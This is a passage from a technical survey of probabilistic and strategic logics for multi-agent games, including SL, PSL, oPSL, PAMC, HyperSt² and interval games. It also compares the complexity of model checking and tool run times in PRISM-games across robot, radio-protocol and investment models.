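- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥1 [F goal₁], because of the main corridor.

No single strategy of robot 1 meets both bounds. If the robot takes the main corridor with probability m, it arrives with probability 0.9(1 − m) against a blocker and 0.9 + 0.1m with a helpful partner. The first bound requires m = 0 and the second requires m = 1. To check whether one strategy can meet both bounds, a designer needs a formula in which the same strategy appears twice.

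### Strategies as variables

Strategy logic (SL) treats strategies as variables. The first version covered two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents that move at the same time. Their formulas first introduce strategies, with ∃x for "there is a strategy x" and ∀x for "for every strategy x", and then assign them to agents. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ¬crash, for a system with three agents, becomes

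∃x ∃y ∀z (1:x, 2:y, 3:z) G ¬crash

Small changes to this formula give claims that ATL cannot express.

- With (1:x, 2:x, 3:z), agents 1 and 2 have to follow the same strategy, like two robots running copies of one program.
- With ∃x ∀z ∃y, agent 2's strategy may depend on agent 3's, but agent 1 needs one that works in every case.
- With a second assignment after G, an agent can change its strategy partway through a run while the others keep theirs.

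Requiring agents to share a strategy can prevent them from reaching a goal. Suppose two robots face a doorway that fits one at a time, and each can go or wait. With separate strategies, one can go while the other waits. If both follow the same deterministic strategy and see the same state, they always act alike, so neither ever goes alone.

SL has no probabilities, and model checking it is decidable even when strategies have unlimited memory. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the size of the formula, meaning that no fixed number of nested exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of …) bounds it. Mogavero and colleagues showed that each switch between ∃ and ∀ in the formula can add another exponential.

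Strategy logic is easier to check when restricted to formulas in which every goal has its own block of quantifiers and assignments. Checking these formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as for ATL*, the version of ATL that combines temporal operators freely. In this fragment, an algorithm can choose actions one step at a time, because the right action depends only on what the other strategies do after the current history. When several goals share a block of quantifiers, the right action may also depend on what those strategies would do in other histories. Equilibria fall outside the fragment because defining them requires comparing the actual run with runs in which somebody deviates.

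### A Nash equilibrium as a formula

Probabilistic strategy logic (PSL) adds random transitions and random strategies to SL. Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced it in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019) because earlier probabilistic logics either seemed unable to express equilibria or needed a special operator for each kind.

In PSL, a probability is a number that a formula can add, multiply and compare with other probabilities. Let P[x₁, x₂](ψ) be the probability of ψ when robot 1 uses x₁ and robot 2 uses x₂. If each robot wants to reach its own goal, the existence of a Nash equilibrium is

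∃x₁ ∃x₂ ( ∀y (P[y, x₂](F goal₁) ≤ P[x₁, x₂](F goal₁)) ∧ ∀y (P[x₁, y](F goal₂) ≤ P[x₁, x₂](F goal₂)) )

In words, there are strategies x₁ for robot 1 and x₂ for robot 2 such that neither robot can become more likely to reach its goal by switching to any strategy y while the other keeps its strategy.

Adding ε to the right-hand side of each comparison turns this into an ε-equilibrium. To select the equilibrium with the largest total, a user adds the condition that no other equilibrium has a higher total. To select the fairest equilibrium instead, the user requires that no other equilibrium has a smaller gap between the two probabilities. None of these changes needs a new operator.

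A PSL payoff is a weighted sum of probabilities. At the crossing, car 1's payoff is −1000 times the probability that both cars go, plus 5 times the probability that it goes alone, and so on. PSL has no operator for rewards that accumulate during a run, such as energy, so rPATL remains more convenient for those.

PSL can also describe partners who are neither hostile nor helpful. In one of Aminof and colleagues' examples, agent 1 needs a strategy that makes ψ certain whenever the other agents respond with an equilibrium among themselves:

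∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ (x₂, …, xₙ are all best responses → P[x₁, …, xₙ](ψ) = 1)

### Why PSL is hard to check

PSL model checking is undecidable when strategies can use unlimited memory, even for a single agent that sees the full state. A model checker evaluates a nested rPATL formula from the inside out, but a nested PSL formula can refer to the same strategy throughout. For example, it can require a strategy x to reach, with probability 1/2, a state from which x reaches another state with probability exactly 1/4. A model checker can't settle the inner claim first, because whether it holds depends on which x is chosen to satisfy the whole formula.

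The problem is decidable if all strategies are memoryless. A memoryless strategy is a finite list of numbers that give the probability of each action in each state, so Aminof and colleagues translate the claim that a strategy exists into a claim that such numbers exist.

Take the evader and the guard again. The evader escapes if they pick different sides, and otherwise it has an even chance of another round. The claim that the evader can escape with probability at least 0.6 is

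∃x ∀y P[x, y](F escaped) ≥ 0.6

Let a be the probability that x picks left and b the probability that y does. They pick the same side with probability m = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so the evader's chance v satisfies v = (1 − m) + mv/2. The PSL formula becomes a statement about numbers:

there is an a between 0 and 1 such that, for every b between 0 and 1, there is a v with v = (1 − m) + mv/2 and v ≥ 0.6.

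The statement is true because a = 1/2 gives m = 1/2 and v = 2/3 for every b. It belongs to real arithmetic, which covers statements built from real numbers with addition, multiplication, comparison, "there is" and "for every". An algorithm can decide all such statements. In a larger model, every state has its own equation for v. The translation must also identify the states from which the chosen strategies can never reach the goal, because the equations alone may have several solutions there.

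The standard algorithm needs memory exponential in the number of variables. Two robots on a five-by-five grid have 625 joint states, and with four moves each, a strategy consists of 2,500 probabilities. The equilibrium formula has four strategies (x₁, x₂ and the two deviations called y), which makes 10,000 variables, not counting those for the probabilities of arriving.

Goals that combine several temporal operators, such as repeatedly visiting one room until another is free, make the problem even harder. The checker converts such a goal into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress towards the goal, whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. In total, the memory is exponential in the size of the model and triply exponential in the size of the formula.

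Aminof and colleagues reduce the complexity with a "vanilla" fragment, in which a P stands directly in front of every temporal operator. If P is nested to a fixed depth, exponential memory is enough. The equilibrium formula above is in this fragment and has depth 1.

A better translation is unlikely to help much, because Aminof and colleagues also translated real arithmetic back into this fragment, using one agent and no nesting. A much faster method for PSL would therefore give a much faster method for real arithmetic. Narrower logics can do better. As Brice and colleagues point out, PSL already assumes that teammates randomise separately, since each has its own strategy variable. But the easiest PSL fragment that covers their team games is only known to be solvable in exponential memory, while their method uses polynomial memory to decide whether a team can beat a given probability.

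Much of the extra computation goes into searching for strategies. Given memoryless strategies x₁ and x₂, checking whether they form an equilibrium takes only polynomial time when each robot's only objective is to reach its goal. Fixing one robot's strategy leaves a Markov decision process for the other, and both of these processes can be solved in polynomial time.

Restricting players to memoryless strategies excludes equilibria that rely on punishing past behaviour. For example, the two cars that cooperate or defect before they meet at the crossing can punish a defector there only if the model's state records the first move. When it does, the PSL formula for the largest total gives 6, while PRISM-games finds 2, because PSL compares whole strategies.

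### Bounds on each step

The probabilistic alternating-time μ-calculus (PAMC) avoids the search for whole strategies. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, define its basic operator for a single step. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.9 Z holds in a state if coalition A can make the next state belong to the set Z with probability at least 0.9. Longer claims use fixed points, sets that stay the same when the rule defining them is applied again:

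- νZ.(safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.9 Z) is the largest set of safe states in which A can always stay in the set for another step with probability at least 0.9.
- μZ.(goal ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.8 Z) is the smallest set that contains the goal and every state from which A can move into the set with probability at least 0.8.

To find the first set, a model checker starts with all safe states. For each state, it solves a matrix game whose entries are the probabilities of staying in the current set, and it removes the state if the game's value is below 0.9. It repeats this until no more states are removed, which takes at most one round per state, plus one to confirm the result. Each matrix game has an exact rational value, so the method avoids value iteration's problem of deciding when to stop.

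However, a bound on each step guarantees little about the whole run. A robot that leaves the safe area with probability 0.1 at every step satisfies the first formula, although it is certain to leave eventually. The second formula can even hold for the worse robot and fail for the better one. A robot that always hurries succeeds with probability 0.8 at each attempt, so it satisfies the formula even when it is ten such moves from its goal, where its chance of arriving is (8/9)¹⁰, or about 0.31. A robot that is always cautious arrives with probability 1 but fails the formula, because each attempt succeeds with probability only 0.5.

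PAMC and PATL can therefore each express properties that the other cannot. PAMC suits requirements that apply separately to each step, such as a limit on the risk a controller may take in any one move.

Its model checking problem is in UP ∩ co-UP, a part of NP ∩ coNP in which every answer has exactly one proof that the checker accepts. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the formula's alternation depth, which measures how deeply μ and ν depend on each other. They implemented it as a plugin, ePMC-PAMC. A second program, PAMCSolver, determines whether any system could satisfy a formula, which can expose contradictory requirements before anyone builds a model.

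Brice and colleagues found that PAMC has the same mismatch between separate and joint random draws as PATL. At the sliding door, the algorithm therefore gives the robots a chance of 1/2 in a single step, while the definition gives them 1/4.

### Comparing several runs

A PSL formula compares strategies from one starting point. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) introduces HyperSt² for turn-based games. Its formulas can compare several independent runs, which may start in different states. For example, a user could require that one strategy make a delivery robot equally likely to succeed from either of two depots.

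Their first example expresses that agent 1 has an optimal strategy. Two runs, A and B, start in the same state. Agent 1 has a strategy for run A that makes the goal at least as likely in A as in B, whatever strategy agent 1 uses in B and whatever strategy agent 2 uses in both runs. This condition is much stronger than a guarantee. If robot 1 chooses its corridor before robot 2 decides whether to block the main one, robot 1 can still guarantee 0.9. But it has no optimal strategy in this sense, because the side corridor is better if robot 2 always blocks and the main one is better if robot 2 never does.

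HyperSt² can also express the welfare-optimal equilibria of rPATL for probabilities without deadlines. Gerlach and colleagues' translation starts six runs to check that no coalition gains by deviating in any state and that no other equilibrium has a larger total. They do not know whether it extends to equilibrium formulas nested inside other operators, and they leave expected rewards and simultaneous moves to future work.

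Checking HyperSt² is undecidable in general but decidable if strategies have a fixed amount of memory, again by translation into real arithmetic. If strategies are memoryless and deterministic, a computer can try every combination of them in exponential time. For each one, it may have to solve a linear system with one equation per tuple of states across the runs, which means 10¹² equations for six runs of a game with 100 states. If the number of runs is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial space.

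### What other agents can notice

Security often depends on whether an agent can tell that something has happened. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) extends PSL to oPSL, in which strategies depend on what agents observe. One new operator expresses that an agent can always distinguish the runs that have a property from those that lack it. A second gives the degree of observability, which is the probability that the agent can be sure of the property, given that it holds.

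In one example, an agent sends a message and another agent, the thief, tries to copy it. With probability 0.1 the thief succeeds and the sender gets a warning, and with probability 0.1 the thief succeeds silently. Otherwise the attempt fails, which looks the same to the sender as a silent success. The message is copied with probability 0.2 and the sender can be sure of it with probability 0.1, so the degree of observability is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

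Mu and colleagues also give a formula for a secret attack, which has the form

∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ (P(ψ) ≥ 0.9 → degree of observability of ψ for agent 1 ≤ 0.1)

The arrow lets the other agents satisfy this formula by choosing strategies that make ψ unlikely, because the condition on secrecy then no longer applies. To express that they can succeed and stay hidden, a user has to replace the arrow with ∧.

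Like PSL, oPSL is undecidable in general but decidable for memoryless strategies. In the memoryless case, model checking takes space triple-exponential in the size of the formula, as for PSL, but double-exponential instead of exponential in the size of the model. The extra exponential arises because the checker must track sets of states as well as single states to determine which runs look the same to an agent.

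### The logics side by side

The next table also includes MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems without probabilities. "Random" strategies include deterministic ones. Complexities are upper bounds unless the table also lists a lower bound.

| Logic | What it can express | Strategies | Model checking | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | What a coalition can enforce on every run | Deterministic | Polynomial time | MCMAS |
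| rPATL | Guaranteed probabilities and expected rewards; welfare-optimal equilibria | Random; coalition members draw together | Turn-based: NP ∩ coNP for most formulas; concurrent: decidability open, values approximated | PRISM-games |
| IRATL | What a team can achieve with or without a shared coin | Random; joint or separate draws | Δ₂ᴾ-complete without numerical bounds; partly open with them | Research solver for reaching a goal |
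| SL | Named, shared and changing strategies; equilibria without probabilities | Deterministic, any memory | Decidable; polynomial in the model, non-elementary in the formula | MCMAS extensions for restricted forms |
| PSL | Comparisons and arithmetic on probabilities; many kinds of equilibrium | Random; separate draws | Undecidable; if memoryless, memory exponential in the model and triple-exponential in the formula | None known |
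| oPSL | PSL, plus what agents can notice | Random; based on observations | Undecidable; if memoryless, memory double-exponential in the model and triple-exponential in the formula | None known |
| PAMC | Probability bounds on each step, combined by fixed points | Random; the algorithm assumes joint draws | UP ∩ co-UP; polynomial in the model for a fixed alternation depth | ePMC-PAMC |
| HyperSt² | Comparisons between several runs of a turn-based game | Random, any memory | Undecidable; decidable for fixed memory; exponential time and PSPACE-hard if memoryless and deterministic | None known |

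## What if the model's probabilities are uncertain?

All the results so far assume that the transition probabilities are exact. Engineers often estimate them from data, and any error carries over into the result. Suppose an engineer watches the hurrying robot make 140 attempts, 14 of which destroy it. The estimated chance of destruction is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.15. If the chance of staying put is fixed at 0.1, each attempt succeeds with probability between 0.75 and 0.85. The chance that the robot ever arrives then lies between 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 and 0.85/0.9 = 0.94, while a model checker given only the estimates computes 0.889.

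The range widens on longer journeys. With ten such moves, the robot arrives with probability between 0.16 and 0.56. Rare events need especially accurate estimates. For example, the earlier robot succeeds with probability 0.0001 per attempt and is destroyed with the same probability, so it arrives with probability 0.5. If the chance of destruction is really 0.0003, it arrives with probability only 0.25.

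Uncertainty can also change which plan is best. Let s be the chance that a hurried attempt succeeds. With two attempts left, hurrying twice succeeds with probability 1.1s, and making a cautious attempt and then a hurried one succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5s.

| Plan | s = 0.75 | s = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, hurry | 0.825 | 0.935 |
| Cautious, hurry | 0.875 | 0.925 |

Neither plan is best for every s. A designer who wants a guarantee should compare their worst cases and choose the plan that starts cautiously, because it never does worse than 0.875.

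### Interval games

He and Parker apply this worst-case reasoning to concurrent games. An interval game gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Choosing probabilities within these bounds that add up to 1 for each state and joint action produces an ordinary concurrent game. An imaginary extra player, called nature, makes this choice.

Nature picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and joint action. This simplifies the calculation, but it can be too pessimistic if one unknown cause, such as the weather, affects many transitions at once.

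The lower bound of a possible transition must also be above zero, so every game within the bounds has the same graph. A model checker can then search the graph once for states from which the goal is certain or impossible. However, the intervals do not cover events that the modeller left out, and an omission can change the answer completely. For example, a robot behind a door that never opens arrives with probability 0, but if the door opens with probability 0.0001 at each attempt, the robot eventually arrives with probability 1 if it keeps trying.

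Small enough errors in the other probabilities do less damage. Solan proved in 2003 that the value of a finite zero-sum game converges to the true value as the probabilities converge to the true ones, provided that impossible transitions stay impossible. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) poses the harder, still open question of whether a player can choose a nearly optimal strategy that remains so for all sufficiently close probabilities.

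### Nature on the opponents' side

If a coalition wants a guarantee against all other agents, nature joins the opponents and, after the players have picked a joint action, picks the probabilities that are worst for the coalition. Nature and the opponents have the same aim, so the model checker can merge them into one player, which leaves a two-player game. He and Parker prove that the game's value is the same if nature has to pick before the players move.

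The model checker does not need to build this larger game. In each round of value iteration, it finds nature's choice for each joint action with a simple rule:

1. Give every possible next state its lower bound.
2. Distribute the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest value and filling each state up to its upper bound before moving on.

For example, suppose the hurrying robot is destroyed with probability 0.05 to 0.15, stays put with probability 0.05 to 0.15 and succeeds with probability 0.7 to 0.9. The lower bounds add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.1 of this goes to destruction, which has the lowest value, and the other 0.1 goes to staying put. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.7 per attempt and eventually arrives with probability 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82.

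With these probabilities, the model checker fills in the matrix game for the state and solves it as usual. In the evader and guard game, suppose the guard catches an evader on the same side with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, rather than exactly 0.5. Nature picks 0.6, and the update becomes v = 0.5 + 0.2v, so the evader can guarantee 0.625 rather than 0.667. If nature helped the evader by picking 0.4, the value would be 0.714. He and Parker suggest reporting both values as a range.

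If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the coalition's strategy achieves at least the lower value whatever the opponents do, apart from numerical error in value iteration. The tool does not bound this error.

### Robust equilibria

When the agents have separate goals, there is no single opponent for nature, which chooses the probabilities, to side with. He and Parker therefore make nature a third player that tries to lower the sum of the two agents' results. They then look for a robust equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals.

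A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every game within the intervals has an equilibrium, because each agent's strategy must be a best response in all of those games. This is stricter than a guarantee, which only requires the best worst case. The robot with two attempts left has no robust equilibrium, even though it is the only agent. If it plans to start cautiously, it would do better to hurry when s = 0.85. If it plans to hurry, it would do better to start cautiously when s = 0.75. Randomising does not help, because a mixture of the two plans is always worse than the better one.

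Allowing a small gain ε from changing plans can solve this problem. If s is the same for both attempts, a robot that starts cautiously could gain at most 0.01 by changing its plan. However, when there is a deadline, nature may pick different probabilities at different steps. If s is 0.85 on the first attempt and 0.75 on the second, hurrying twice succeeds with probability 0.925 and starting cautiously with 0.875, so ε must be at least 0.05.

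Finding an equilibrium of the three-player game is also not enough. In an example from He and Parker, two players each pick A or B once, and nature picks p between 0.2 and 0.4. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both pick B, their total is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2. The payoffs are then 0.4 and 0.8, and neither player gains by switching. But if p is 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 and would get 0.7 by switching to A, so (B, B) is not a robust equilibrium. The pair (A, A) is robust because p does not affect its payoffs or those of a player who switches.

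The algorithm therefore tests every candidate. For each player, it keeps the other player's strategy fixed and calculates the most the player could gain by deviating under any probabilities within the intervals. It discards the candidate if either player's gain exceeds ε. From the remaining candidates, it keeps the one with the largest worst-case total. Only the total is guaranteed, so one agent may get less than its reported share under other probabilities within the intervals.

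### How much longer does it take?

He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games for two players or coalitions and compared it with the ordinary algorithms. They replaced every probability other than 0 and 1 with an interval, which in most models extended 0.01 on each side of the original value. The next table gives some of the solving times in seconds.

| Query | Model | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
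|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed result | Two robots, 12 × 12 grid | 20,450 | 16.2 | 31.7 |
| Guaranteed result | Radio protocol (Aloha) | 2,237,981 | 4,669.5 | 4,260.6 |
| Equilibrium | Two robots, 8 × 8 grid | 3,970 | 1.0 | 54.7 |
| Equilibrium | Two robots, 12 × 12 grid | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,895.6 |
| Equilibrium | Radio protocol with a deadline | 413,035 | 4.0 | 3,306.2 |
| Equilibrium | Shared radio channel | 10,591 | 577.6 | 614.5 |

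Computing guaranteed results took at most about twice as long with intervals. The large radio protocol was faster with intervals than without, because value iteration needed fewer rounds. Computing equilibria could take hundreds of times longer. The largest model solved for equilibria within two hours had about 0.4 million states, compared with more than 2 million for guaranteed results. When each robot's goal was to minimise its expected number of steps, the algorithm found no robust equilibrium on the grid, even with intervals of ±0.01.

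Intervals this narrow can still change a result considerably. On a 4 × 4 grid with a deadline of 4 steps, robot 1's guaranteed probability of arriving without a crash fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On a 12 × 12 grid with a deadline of 12 steps, it fell from 0.52 to 0.42, because small losses add up along a longer path.

The published results for costs need more caution. When intervals replaced the exact probabilities, robot 1's expected number of steps on the 12 × 12 grid fell from 13.15 to 12.84. A worst case over intervals that include the original probabilities cannot be better than the original result, so nature seems to have helped robot 1 here. The paper defines nature as the opponent of the player who maximises, and in this query robot 1 minimises. A user who needs an upper limit on a cost should check whether nature is maximising or minimising it.

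### Learning a game from samples

An interval is useful only if it contains the true probability. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) build the set of possible probabilities from repeated runs of a two-player game. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the result must be correct to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

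The algorithm knows the states, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but not the probabilities. For each state and joint action, it keeps all the distributions that are close to the observed frequencies. After n observations, the absolute differences may add up to at most

r = √((2/n) · ln((2^|S| − 2)/δ′))

where |S| is the number of states and δ′ is a small share of δ. Four times as many observations roughly halve r. The algorithm directs both players towards joint actions that it has not yet observed often enough, using the strategy with the best worst-case chance of getting there.

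If H is the deadline and R the largest reward per step, replacing the estimated probabilities with any others in the set changes an agent's expected result by at most Δ = ½RH²r. The deadline is squared because the error in predicting the state can grow at every step, and rewards add up over all steps.

The algorithm stops collecting data when Δ is at most ε/4 and then looks for a robust ε-equilibrium. Suppose the true game has an exact equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating. Under other probabilities in the set, an agent's result can change by up to 2Δ, whether or not it deviates, so it can gain at most 4Δ ≤ ε by deviating. The exact equilibrium is therefore also a robust ε-equilibrium. If the search finds none, the true game has no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies.

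With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm therefore returns one of two correct results:

- an ε-equilibrium of the true game, whose total is within ε of the best exact equilibrium if there is one
- a certificate that no exact memoryless equilibrium exists.

The algorithm may not issue the certificate even when it would be true. It issued the certificate in all ten runs on one game without an exact equilibrium. In Hide-or-Run, which also has no exact equilibrium and resembles the doorway game, it instead returned an ε-equilibrium in which a player hides with probability 0.999.

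The method needs a lot of data. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it took 5.9 million runs to learn a game with four states and a deadline of three steps. By the formula, each joint action in each state needs about 580,000 observations. Three other small games took between 6.9 and 43 million runs. For the last of these, choosing joint actions at random took 730 million runs. The proven bound on the number of runs grows with H⁴ and 1/ε², and the measured exponents were close, at 3.94 and 2.11.

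The guarantee depends on a central learner that controls both players and can reach every relevant state and joint action. This works for a simulator or a team's own robots, but not for an opponent that refuses to take part. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) takes a decentralised approach to games where players take turns.

### PATL under small changes

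In February 2026, Berthon and colleagues studied whole PATL formulas under uncertain probabilities, for coalitions whose members have limited memory and may not see the full state. A formula holds robustly if it holds in every model whose transition probabilities each differ from their estimates by at most ε.

In their example, two companies share a river whose water quality is low, normal or high. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the quality is normal and both treat their wastewater, it becomes high. If only one does, it becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. One company can therefore guarantee high quality at the next step with probability 0.5, so the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X high] holds. With ε = 0.05, it can guarantee only 0.45 and the formula fails, while the two companies together can still guarantee 0.95. The changes here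 also apply to transitions with probability 0 or 1, which the interval games do not change.

Berthon and colleagues also allow several probabilities to depend on the same unknown number. Suppose the quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x when one company treats its wastewater, and stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.25. One company can then make the quality high two steps later with probability (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is at least 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary independently over the same ranges, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

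The paper's stated aim is to find strategies that withstand such changes, but under its formal definition the formula is checked in each model separately, so a coalition could use a different strategy for each one. Suppose a robot gets through the left door with probability 0.5 + x and the right door with probability 0.5 − x, where x may be positive or negative. For every x, at least one door gives it a chance of 0.5 or more, but a robot that does not know x cannot tell which.

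For coalitions that do not randomise, checking a formula is in NP^NP (also written Σ₂ᴾ), the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for NP problems. This holds for changes of up to ε and for a fixed number of unknowns like x. If the number of unknowns is unlimited and the coalition may randomise, the problem reduces to real arithmetic with three alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every". These results are upper bounds. Berthon and colleagues did not build a tool.

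## What limits the number of agents and the size of the grid?

In 2020, PRISM-games took about four minutes to calculate one robot's guaranteed chance of crossing a 24 × 24 grid in 24 steps without hitting a second robot. The model had 330,626 states. A third robot could stand in any of the 576 cells, which would increase the model to about 190 million states, fifty times as many as the largest model that Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved that year.

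### Another robot or a larger grid

If n robots each occupy one cell of an l × l grid, there are up to l²ⁿ joint positions. If each robot can stay still or move in one of four directions, there are 5ⁿ joint actions. The table is for a 10 × 10 grid and assumes that one round of value iteration takes a microsecond for each pair of joint position and joint action.

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Time for one round |
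|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 17 hours |

On a 10 × 10 grid, each extra robot multiplies the time by 100 × 5 = 500. Doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of positions by 4ⁿ for n robots, which is 16 for two robots and 256 for four. The time therefore grows polynomially with the side of the grid and exponentially with the number of robots. Adding a third robot to a 10 × 10 grid increases the number of positions as much as keeping two robots and enlarging the grid to about 32 × 32.

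The published models of two robots crossing an l × l grid have l⁴ − 2l² + 2 states, slightly fewer than the l⁴ possible pairs of positions. Each robot has to move at every step and can never return to its starting corner, so the model never reaches a state in which only one robot is still in its corner.

The number of transitions grows even faster than the number of states. Each robot has up to three directions to choose from, and each attempt has up to three outcomes, so with two robots a state can have up to (3 × 3)² = 81 transitions. The average rises from 29 on a 4 × 4 grid to 70 on a 24 × 24 grid, where a smaller share of positions is at the edge. With three robots the maximum is 729, so a 12 × 12 grid would have about 3 million states and up to 2.2 billion transitions. Storing each transition as a probability and the number of the next state takes about 12 bytes, or up to 26 gigabytes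 for the whole model, which is more than the 16 gigabytes available in the 2020 tests.

### Deadlines, batteries and money

A deadline usually adds little computation, because each step takes one round of value iteration. If the deadline equals the side of the grid, doubling the side gives 16 times as many states and twice as many rounds, so the solving time should grow 32-fold. In the 2020 tests, the solving time rose from 1.1 to 35.4 seconds between sides of 8 and 16, and from 5.7 to 185.2 seconds between 12 and 24, a factor of about 32 both times. The strategy is larger with a deadline, since it needs a separate set of probabilities for every state and every number of steps left. On the 24 × 24 grid, that makes nearly 8 million sets.

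Deadlines require more computation when two agents have separate goals and only one goal has a deadline, because the tool then adds a step counter to the state. On the 8 × 8 grid, a deadline of 8 steps raised the number of states from 3,970 to 36,773, and a deadline of 16 steps raised it to 67,525. Solving the one-shot games took 77 seconds for the shorter deadline and 3,513 seconds for the longer one. When both robots had a deadline of 8 steps, the tool didn't need a counter, and solving the games took one second.

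The state must include anything else that affects the future. If each of n robots has a battery with 21 possible charge levels, the number of states grows by a factor of 21ⁿ. Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid with these batteries have 4.4 million states, and three have 9.3 billion. In the model of three users sharing a radio channel, doubling each user's energy from 10 transmissions to 20 increased the number of states from 10,591 to 78,181, a factor of 7.4. This factor approaches 2³ = 8 as the batteries get larger.

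Tracking money can add more states than tracking energy, because money can take so many different values. In the investment game, each of n investors has three options every month, so there are 3ⁿ combinations of choices in the first month and 9ⁿ over two months. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report 758 states for three investors over two months, 6,644 for four and 59,294 for five. Each of these numbers is one more than the number of investment histories, including the empty one, so merging histories removes almost no states from these models. Three investors over four months need 279,182 states.

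In the radio protocol where senders wait a random time after a failed transmission, the maximum wait doubles with each failure, up to a cap. Raising the cap from two doublings to six increased the three-user model from 5,111 states to 3.3 million.

### What one state costs

To update a state in a turn-based game, the model checker compares the available actions once. In a concurrent game, it solves a linear program, or searches for all equilibria if the agents have separate goals. It repeats this work for every unsettled state in every iteration.

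A linear program is fast to solve when its matrix is small. Solving took an average of about 23 microseconds per state and round on both the 12 × 12 and 24 × 24 grids. Larger coalitions make the matrices much bigger. If two robots with five moves each face two others, each matrix has 25 × 25 = 625 entries. With five robots on each side, it has almost 10 million.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that solving time depends more on the number of choices each coalition has than on the number of players. In their radio protocol model, which has 3.3 million states, hardly any state offers anybody a choice, and solving took about 1.8 microseconds per state and round. In their model of service providers that warn each other about customers, the coalitions have up to 16 and 8 actions, and solving took about 315 microseconds per state and round. The service provider model therefore took longer in total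 (6,762 seconds, compared with 3,836 for the radio protocol), although it has only 0.7 million states and the radio protocol needed more than 600 rounds.

Brice and colleagues compared private and shared randomness in pursuit games, and their results show the effect of one extra agent. In one game, two team members and a pursuer move among four points, and each can go to any point at every step. That gives 4³ = 64 states with 64 joint actions each, or 4,096 transitions. With a third team member there are 256 states and 65,536 transitions, and PRISM-games took 7.3 seconds instead of 1.6. The number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time. With private randomness, an exact solver finished a 64-state game with 729 transitions in 14 seconds but ran out of time after ten minutes on the 64-state game with 4,096 transitions.

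The time needed to compute equilibria is harder to predict. When two robots each tried to minimise their expected number of steps, solving the one-shot games took 228 seconds on a 12 × 12 grid and 3,272 seconds on a 16 × 16 grid. The larger grid has three times as many states and needed only a few more rounds, so the average game must have taken nearly four times as long to solve. The robots had almost the same choices in both models, which suggests that the payoffs made the games harder to solve.

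Running time also depends on the solver. On a covariant game with 16 actions per player, the SMT solver Yices took 765 seconds and Z3 took 4,238. The number of equilibria can also change greatly depending on whether players maximise rewards or minimise costs. The dispersion game with 523,251 equilibria has only 4,095 when its rewards are treated as costs, and Yices then took 6 seconds instead of 6,368.

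With three or more players, the time depends heavily on how many supports the tool can rule out before it calls the numerical optimiser. In a majority voting game for three players with five actions each, the first test eliminated 88% of the supports, and the optimiser took 337 seconds on the rest. In the covariant game of the same size, the first test eliminated only 48%, and the optimiser took 5,801 seconds.

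How the agents are grouped also changes the search. Four independent robots with five moves each have 31⁴, or about 920,000, combinations of supports. If they form two coalitions of two, each coalition has 25 joint actions, and there are about 10¹⁵ pairs of supports. However, the equilibrium conditions are harder to solve for the independent robots, because they contain products of the robots' probabilities.

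### How large the solved models are

The 2020 tests allowed two hours for each model. When players had a choice in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues could compute guaranteed values for games with up to hundreds of thousands of states and equilibria for games with up to tens of thousands. Models with few choices could be much larger. The largest had 3.8 million states and 29 million transitions, mostly because of a step counter, and the tool solved it in about 22 minutes.

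He and Parker reran many of the same models in 2026 as a baseline for their interval games. The table compares the times, in seconds, for solving the games with exact probabilities.

| Result | Model | States | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Guaranteed | Robots, 12 × 12 grid, expected steps | 20,450 | 23.2 | 16.1 |
| Guaranteed | Service providers | 104,897 | 776 | 3,522 |
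| Guaranteed | Service providers | 714,849 | 6,762 | 39,082 |
| Equilibrium | Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Equilibrium | Phone power control | 32,812 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
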